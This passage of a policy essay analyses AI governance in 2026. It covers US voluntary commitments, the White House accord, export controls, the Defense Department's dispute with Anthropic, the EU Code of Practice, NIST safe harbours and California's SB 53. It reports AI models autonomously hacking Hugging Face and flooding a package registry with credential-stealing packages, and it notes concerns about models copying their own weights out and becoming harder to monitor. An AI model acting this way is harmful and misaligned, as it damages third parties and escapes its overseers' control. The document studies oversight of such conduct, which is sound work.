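How well outsiders can hold developers to their pledges depends on what the pledges say. Anyone could check in February 2025 whether a Seoul signatory had published a framework, but nobody can check a promise to support outside testing where appropriate, because the company decides when it is appropriate. The Paris repository could become a useful record, but the signatories still have to build it and agree on the format. It would also depend on developers publishing their evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models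 for self-replication and cyber attack skills, as Zhang and colleagues note, but has not disclosed the evaluations, so outsiders cannot compare the results with those of other developers.

The reply is weaker still because developers choose whether to sign. A developer that expects to look bad in a shared repository can stay out of it, so readers will mainly see results from companies that were comfortable publishing them. Penalties would not solve this in a voluntary pledge, because they would give a reluctant company another reason not to sign. BetaKit doubts that the Paris commitments will be effective without broader support, especially from the United States and China. The critics are right about this, since most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

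## Voluntary agreements alongside other tools in US federal policy

In 2026 the US government asked AI developers to show it their models before release, signed a safety accord with six of them, restricted foreign access to one developer's models, and tried to remove the same developer from federal contracts. This is parallel use, in which a government keeps using a non-binding text while it also acts through other tools. Some of the parallel actions in cyber operations are secret, but most of those in AI policy are public, which makes it easier to see which tool produced a result.

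### The 2023 commitments and the Biden order

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same subjects took effect. No such federal regulation followed, so the commitments are nominally still in effect.

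That October, President Biden added a legal duty through an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to a briefing on Mondaq. The companies had made their voluntary commitments themselves, so revoking the order did not end them, but without enforcement they may have no effect.

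### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, the release led the Trump administration to consider government review of new models for the first time. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which models with serious security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, this would have been a licensing system in which developers had to prove such models safe before release, much as drug companies do with new drugs.

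Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited leading AI executives. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before release.

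Accounts differ on how much the order changed in those twelve days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) finds the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. If that was the draft Trump rejected, mandatory review was already gone before Sacks objected, and his objection changed only details.

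The administration contrasted the order with Biden's approach, which it called top-down, and said that Trump worked "hand-in-hand with American industry", as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, objected that companies could still release powerful models as before. Both descriptions are accurate, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order also created institutions, including classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and a review window that the government manages. A later president or Congress that wanted mandatory review could build on these.

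On 4 August the White House brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies together to clear up confusion about what it expected of them. It then kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). It is reasonable to keep the NSA's tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rest of the rules, because small companies that were not at the meeting cannot tell what cooperation would involve, and outsiders cannot check whether the large companies have cooperated.

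### Testing agreements and the export directive

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that tests AI models by agreement with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute, dropping "safety" from its title, but kept the agreements. CSIS reports that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 so that it could assess their models' capabilities and security implications before release.

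The agreements probably survived the change of government because both sides benefit. Officials learn what a model can do months before they could from press reports, and the developer gets free testing from people with access to classified knowledge about weapons and hacking. But a developer that dislikes the results may release the model anyway.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is probably why the directive was based on citizenship. Read literally, it would block Anthropic's own foreign engineers as well as customers abroad. CSIS takes the episode as a sign that the administration will set aside its dislike of regulation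 when a model's abilities exceed what the voluntary arrangements were designed to handle. Its analysis ends in June, so it does not cover what happened to the directive later.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models and data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed other incidents, and by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands between them, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

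The breach exposed a gap in the June order, which lets officials review a finished model in the last 30 days before release. OpenAI's models did the damage while the company was still testing them, so such a review would have come too late to prevent it.

Congress began to consider binding rules. In mid-September senators were debating a "duty of care". A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the commerce secretary could then ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Two weeks later the White House produced an agreement instead.

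### The accord of 29 September

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence is subtitled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Several other executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whose company does have a testing agreement with CAISI.

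The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text that Trump posted. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
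- It empowers an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- It works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- It gives an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the teams and auditors and receiving their reports.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. The text adds that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

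Asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding," but it is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, names no auditors and does not specify what they must test.

The phrase "operating as intended" causes a less obvious problem. Suppose Northlake, the invented developer, had set its alarm to go off when its model broke into 15 of the 20 replica networks instead of three. The model breaks into four, so no alarm goes off, and Northlake releases it without new safeguards. An auditor who asks only whether the control operated as Northlake intended will find that it did. To object, the auditor would have to question the number itself, and the accord does not clearly give auditors that job. The accord also has no counterpart to the risk thresholds in the Seoul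 pledge.

The accord does cover training, which the earlier measures missed. A company that took its controls seriously would be watching its models at the stage when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. TNOnline's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model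 Forum, an industry group.

The dates make the accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't, although outsiders will know only if the company or the government tells them. Officials were also still using the accord two months later, as the agenda for the meeting. But the companies will write the minimum standards for their own controls, so they could meet every deadline with weak standards.

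### The Defense Department and Anthropic's usage limits

When the government buys AI models, it becomes a customer, and the developer's terms can restrict how it uses them. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic did not allow customers to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Companies write their own usage policies, just as they write their own safety frameworks, but a usage policy can bind the customer once it becomes part of a contract.

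Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. After it refused, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another statute while it considered the case.

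The department argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy, and that the law already forbids unlawful surveillance. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets alone and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can infer from data that is legal to buy. The department's first point is strong in a democracy. It justifies switching suppliers, but does not obviously justify a label that also drives away a company's other customers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline and said that it kept similar limits. If it did, the dispute was at least partly about who sets the limits.

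The National (2026) cites Anthropic as an example of a company that the White House has regulated despite the administration's commitment to deregulation. Federal policy towards Anthropic was hard to predict. Within eight months the government tried to end the company's federal business, restricted foreigners' access to its models, invited it to the White House to discuss voluntary rules, and signed an accord with its chief executive.

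### What each tool can do

| Tool | What it gives officials | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements and the June order | Knowledge of a model before release | Stop the release |
| September accord | Promises about controls during training, audits and boards | Compel a company to keep them |
| Export directive | A legal bar on foreign access | Make the model safer for those who still have it |
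| Procurement | Pressure on companies that want federal business | Reach companies that can do without it |

When officials wanted to force a result in 2026, they used legal powers instead of the voluntary texts. The export directive rested on export law, and the measures against Anthropic rested on procurement law and presidential authority. Neither depended on whether a company had broken a safety promise. In the procurement dispute, officials penalised Anthropic for refusing to give up a limit it had set for itself.

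The tools can also interfere with one another. Voluntary access works only if developers expect that cooperation will not be used against them, and a directive like that of 12 June may make them doubt it. Suppose Northlake thinks that showing officials its model would raise the chance of an export block from 5% to 15%, and that a block would cost it $1 billion in foreign sales. Cooperation would have an expected cost of $100 million, not counting any delay. Northlake might still take part, to keep on good terms with the government or because officials would learn about the model anyway, but it would have a reason to share as little as possible. There is no public evidence that test results led to the directive, but the problem arises even if developers only suspect that they did.

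Harsher tools can also help voluntary agreements, because a company may take a voluntary request more seriously when it knows that the government has such tools and has recently used them. That could explain why Anthropic signed in September, even though it had more reason than anyone to decline. But Anthropic had also been calling for more oversight of AI for years, so its signature is weak evidence that pressure worked.

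### The argument over self-policing

Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch anyone who misused them. Vice President JD Vance defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

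Trump's point about complexity fits badly with the accord, since an external auditor is an outsider too. National Law Review argues more convincingly that developers know things about their systems that regulators don't, and that a rule prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete. It favors requiring a company to have controls and then letting someone independent test them, as already happens at banks and public companies. The accord lacks the legal audit requirement that those industries have, and a regulator that can act on the result. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step but thought it left open other questions about governing frontier models.

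Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Of these points, the race is the hardest for the accord's defenders to answer. If Northlake spends two extra months on testing, it may lose customers to a rival that does not. An agreement among all the leading developers could solve this, since none would have to slow down alone. But each signatory to the accord designs its own controls, so a company can sign and still do less than its rivals.

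Internal controls also fail when managers overrule them. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord addresses this by sending reports to independent board members, which would help only if the warnings reached them and they were willing to delay a product.

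Trump has promised that law enforcement will deal with misuse. That works best against a person who uses a model to commit a crime. It works less well when a model acts without instructions, because US computer crime law mostly punishes people who intend to break in. The civil courts may do more. In a class action over the Hugging Face breach, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that its models acted autonomously. A win for them would give every developer a financial reason to keep the accord's promises, even if the government never enforces them. The administration has not ruled out such pressure either. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration's interagency Super Intelligence Force is studying how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, and that the Federal Trade Commission has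 opened an investigation.

The Senate's proposed duty of care might well have stalled even without the accord, because Trump opposed federal legislation and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus in Congress was elusive. The accord did give Johnson, who attended the White House meeting and preferred voluntary commitments, a signed agreement to cite.

Some signatories wanted more than the accord. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it "a start", and by early November Anthropic had sent members of Congress a draft bill. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models and publish safety plans, and outside evaluators to report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker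 Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by then had done that much harm. A judge could act before any harm occurred, but the department would have to show that the next incident was likely to be far worse than those disclosed so far.

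## Voluntary texts as a way to prove compliance with the law

A company gains no legal protection by keeping the promises in the White House accord. The European Union and some US states have tried a different arrangement. A statute imposes a duty on companies, and following a voluntary text is one accepted way to show they have met it. Companies that don't follow the text must still meet the duty.

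Legislators rely on voluntary texts partly because technical detail dates quickly, and a separate text can be revised without a new law. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it doesn't specify how many days the testers need or whether they may be employees. Without the EU's Code of Practice, each company would have to guess what the regulator wanted.

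### How experts drafted the Code of Practice

The Act imposes two sets of duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Under Article 53, every provider must document its model, inform the businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must also evaluate their models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

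The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to turn these duties into a code. According to the European Commission, the work began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants, three rounds of consultation, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine of the experts as chairs and vice-chairs. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, also leads the International AI Safety Report.

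Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, which came out about ten weeks late, on 10 July. That was just over three weeks before the duties began to apply. Companies had a reason to want it finished, even if they disliked parts of it. Without an adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could have written common rules itself and applied them to every provider.

The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then found the Code adequate. States never made an official judgment of this kind about the Tallinn Manual.

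### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

Only providers of models with systemic risk need this chapter. According to a summary by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, a signatory must write a safety framework, give it to the AI Office and carry it out. The framework must cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, and explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable.

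Until now, Northlake, the invented developer, could keep its test results to itself. As a signatory, it has to send the AI Office a report before it puts the model on the EU market, and justify the remaining risk. It should also hire independent outside evaluators for each new model of this class, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. The chapter recommends giving evaluators access for at least 20 business days. For its most capable models, Northlake should bring outside evaluators back at least every six months.

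Northlake must also set a security goal that covers, at a minimum, insiders and non-state outside attackers. The drafters count a model as an insider if it copies its own weights out of the company.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Northlake would have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

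The company still chooses the most important number, the threshold. Northlake could keep its threshold of a quarter of utility networks if it could defend that choice to the AI Office. This example does not show how well real signatories' frameworks justify their thresholds.

### What following the Code proves

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out three routes to compliance, and Article 55 has the same three for models with systemic risk. A provider may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. It may instead comply with such a standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

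Only the harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. Suppose Northlake follows every measure in the relevant text and releases its model, but the Commission later suspects that the model's filter against hacking requests is too weak for Article 55. If the text is a harmonised standard that covers such filters, the Commission must presume that Northlake complied unless evidence shows otherwise. If the text is the Code, there is no such presumption. Northlake can reasonably argue that the measures it took were enough, but the Commission may conclude that the Act required more. The Code, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

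In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) said that its enforcement against signatories would focus on whether they keep to the Code, and that it may treat commitments carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. In practice, a provider that expects the regulator to check little beyond the Code may therefore have something close to a presumption of conformity. But this rests on enforcement policy, which the Commission can change. The guidelines themselves are not binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on them explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

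Article 56, as adopted in 2024, also let the Commission give a code "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure. The finding that the Code is adequate was a smaller step that left the Code voluntary.

### Three providers under the same law

Suppose that Northlake and two rivals, Eastmere and Southfell, all sell models with systemic risk in the EU. Northlake signs the whole Code, Eastmere signs only the safety chapter, and Southfell signs nothing, but all three have the same legal duties.

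| Duty | Northlake | Eastmere | Southfell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model | Follows the Code | Must justify its own method | Must justify its own method |
| Have a copyright policy | Follows the Code | Must justify its own method | Must justify its own method |
| Summarise the training data | Uses the official template | Uses the official template | Uses the official template |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Follows the Code | Follows the Code | Must justify its own method |
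| Report serious incidents | Meets the Code's deadlines | Meets the Code's deadlines | Must show that it reports "without undue delay" |

Signing makes no difference to the training data summary, because the Act itself tells every provider to use the AI Office's template.

Southfell has the most to explain. The Commission suggests that providers in its position carry out a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code. Suppose Southfell's employees attack 20 replica networks for three months, but no outsider tests the model. In the gap analysis, Southfell has to explain why its employees would find and report the same problems as independent evaluators. It could argue that they know the model better and had far more than 20 days. The Commission might accept this or ask for access to test the model itself.

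Eastmere is in the same position as xAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only, and notes that it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The option to sign individual chapters became public a week after the Code did, according to *AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A company may also withdraw its signature at any time.

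Meta is in Southfell's position. When it refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code went far beyond the Act. The Commission denies this and says the Code is guidance that creates no new duties. The 20 days for evaluators do not appear in Article 55, so Meta's objection is reasonable if the Commission treats them as a minimum, but they are only an example if it accepts other ways of testing properly. No public decision yet shows which it will do.

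The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers. Google signed the Code but did not join the Paris call. This is probably partly because the Code makes it easier to comply with a law that Google must follow anyway, while the Paris text offered no legal benefit. The two texts also contain different promises.

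### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still prefers to begin with them. Providers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million risks a fine of up to 15% of a year's sales. Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI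 risk* (2026) gives a maximum of 7%, but that is the Act's limit for prohibited practices, such as social scoring.

The Commission first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's note on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which can't be right, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that the Commission had used its powers that week. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which may be the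 source of the later date.

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These safety and security questions closely follow the Code's safety chapter. A larger group had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. According to Euractiv, these were companies that had not published a training data summary or had not answered informal questions. The Commission put the total at more than 30 companies, most of which probably received only the copyright questions.

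Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". The word "simple" may mislead providers into thinking a reply is optional. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and each request must list the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Euractiv adds that if a company does not reply, the European Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not answering.

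In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' attacks on outside systems, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission had already asked both companies about the attacks once, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. As of early December, it had not announced a fine against any model provider.

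### What the Code added after the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence so far that the Code changes companies' behavior comes from incident reporting. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI told the AI Office as well as the public. The Institute for Law & AI's analysis *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* questions whether the Act's own wording required this.

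Article 55 makes providers report "serious incidents", but Parliament had defined that term for finished AI systems before it added rules on models. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face attack, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, which the attack did not damage. The Code fills this gap because its signatories, including OpenAI, promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model was directly or indirectly involved.

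The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, so a provider that had not signed would have faced the same demand from the regulator, but would not have promised to meet it. OpenAI might also have reported anyway, since it was making the attack public. More discouragingly, OpenAI did not report a less prominent case to the AI Office. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

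OpenAI may have had legal grounds for its silence, because the Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. LawAI argues that the Act still covered the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. By this argument, an attack by internal models alone might go unreported, even by a signatory. The Code's drafters could do little about that, because a voluntary way to comply with the Act cannot extend its duties to models it does not cover.

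### Whether signatories get easier treatment

On paper, signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has advantages. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would not treat signatories as being in breach if they had not yet put every commitment into practice, but that leniency ended on 2 August 2026. Other advantages remain, including a possible reduction in fines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

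There is little evidence yet of how this works in practice. The Commission has not published the list of companies that received the August requests. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called them simple requests and said dialogue with all the companies was continuing. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. This may favour signatories, who have a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, although a company can also talk to the AI Office without signing.

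The two companies that the Commission is publicly known to have questioned about the attacks have both signed the whole Code, so signing did not protect them from questions. This does not show that signing made no difference, because their models had caused the best-known incidents of the year. It would be more useful to compare them with a non-signatory in similar trouble. Meta, which has not signed, has also disclosed an incident, but no public report shows how the Commission handled it.

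The AI Office has a practical reason to favour signatories, which are easier to check. If Northlake and Eastmere follow the same chapter, one official can check both against the same list of measures, but assessing Southfell's own methods takes someone who can judge from scratch whether they are good enough. In July the office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Lawfare cites a report by the Swiss group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

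A short checklist does not help much if the answers are wrong. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and the computing power used in training. If Northlake reports that outside evaluators had 20 days with its model, an official can tick the box without knowing whether they saw the version it later released.

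### The NIST framework and the US safe harbours

US states have most often used the AI Risk Management Framework in this way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, published the framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The voluntary framework groups its advice under four activities: governing AI within an organisation, mapping the risks, measuring them and managing them. It applies to hospitals and banks as much as to developers, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

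Two states attached a safe harbour to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, meaning a legal provision that protects a company from liability if it followed a named standard. Colorado did so in its AI Act of 2024, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Under the act, an employer whose screening program unfairly rejected older applicants would have had a defence against the state attorney general if it met two conditions. It had to discover and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be otherwise in compliance with the NIST framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard or a comparable text. The employer had to prove that it met both conditions.

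Employers never got to use this defence. Colorado's legislators postponed the Act until June 2026, then passed a replacement in May that dropped the defence. The new law relies mainly on notices and explanations for people affected by automated decisions. A company can prove that it sent a notice without showing how it manages risk, so a safe harbour based on NIST would have been much less useful.

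The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans only certain deliberate conduct, such as developing or using an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Under its safe harbour, a company "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework. A company that learns of the violation from feedback or adversarial testing is protected even if it follows no framework.

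The employer with the biased screening program would probably not need the Texas defence, because under the statute an unequal effect alone is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. The defence would be more useful to a company whose review finds that one of its teams deliberately built a program to exclude older people.

| Text | Legal effect of following it | What the company must still show |
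|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | The regulator presumes compliance | That it met the standard |
| EU Code of Practice | The company may rely on it to show compliance | If challenged, that the Code's measures were enough |
| NIST supplement in Texas | Part of a defence to liability | That its internal review found the violation |
| NIST framework in Colorado (repealed) | Part of a defence to liability | That it found and cured the violation |

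The European texts help a company show that it complied with the law, while the American defences apply when it has violated the law. The American defences are also harder to apply, because NIST did not write its framework for courts. The EU Code mostly avoids this problem. "Substantial" compliance with the Code could mean that Northlake gave its evaluators 18 days instead of 20. The NIST framework advises organisations to consider their tolerance for risk, and substantial compliance with that advice is harder to define. A judge would probably have to rely on expert witnesses.

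Texas law also refers to the most recent version of the supplement, so NIST can change what protects a company there without a vote in the Texas legislature. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework. Similar edits to the supplement would automatically change the terms of the Texas defence. In the EU, the AI Office has to send signatories an updated Code and invite them to sign again. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to follow frameworks that the developers write themselves.

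### Whether a costly choice is still voluntary

A company that ignores the EU Code faces extra paperwork, probably more questions and possibly a larger fine. Whether its choice is still voluntary depends on how much of this burden comes from the Code rather than the Act.

Suppose Southfell's own safety methods cost €4 million a year and the Code's would cost €5 million. If Southfell does not sign the Code, it must also spend €2 million explaining its methods and answering the AI Office. Signing is then €1 million cheaper, although Southfell prefers its own methods. But Southfell would have to spend €1.5 million of that €2 million even if the Code did not exist, because the Act would still require it to prove compliance. Only the other €0.5 million is a cost of refusing to sign. Without that €0.5 million, using its own methods would cost €5.5 million, and Southfell would still sign. In this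 case the pressure on Southfell comes from the Act, and the Code offers a cheaper way to prove compliance.

That defence of the Code is persuasive about signing, since Meta and xAI have shown that large companies can refuse all or part of the Code and stay on the European market. It is less persuasive about the content, because if the Commission judges every alternative by its distance from the Code, Southfell will have to match the Code anyway, without the benefits of signing. Mätzler's account of the first requests suggests that this may be happening. He writes that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way, whereas Article 53 requires only adequate means of meeting the statutory duties.

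The Commission could reply that it needs some standard, and that a text shaped by 1,400 participants is better than an official's intuition. LawAI calls the Code and the guidelines together the most authoritative reading of the Act apart from a court ruling. A provider that thinks they are too strict can ask the Court of Justice to overrule the Commission, but normally only after receiving an adverse decision. Meta can afford such a lawsuit more easily than a developer with 50 employees, so the Code is less voluntary for small companies.

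In Texas, a company risks almost nothing by ignoring the NIST supplement, because the statute bans little that a company would do by accident and offers other defences. NIST's text is therefore fully voluntary, but the safe harbour gives companies little reason to follow it.

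## Laws that bind developers to their own safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each of the state's largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state doesn't write or approve these frameworks, but if a developer violates its own, the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million.

### What SB 53 requires

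California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning, and a company is covered once it starts a training run it intends to be that large. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose gross revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

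It is unclear how many companies the law covers. In June 2026 CSIS concluded from public estimates of computing power that it would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That count was probably too low, because such estimates miss models still in training. METR lists Google and Anthropic among the developers the law governs.

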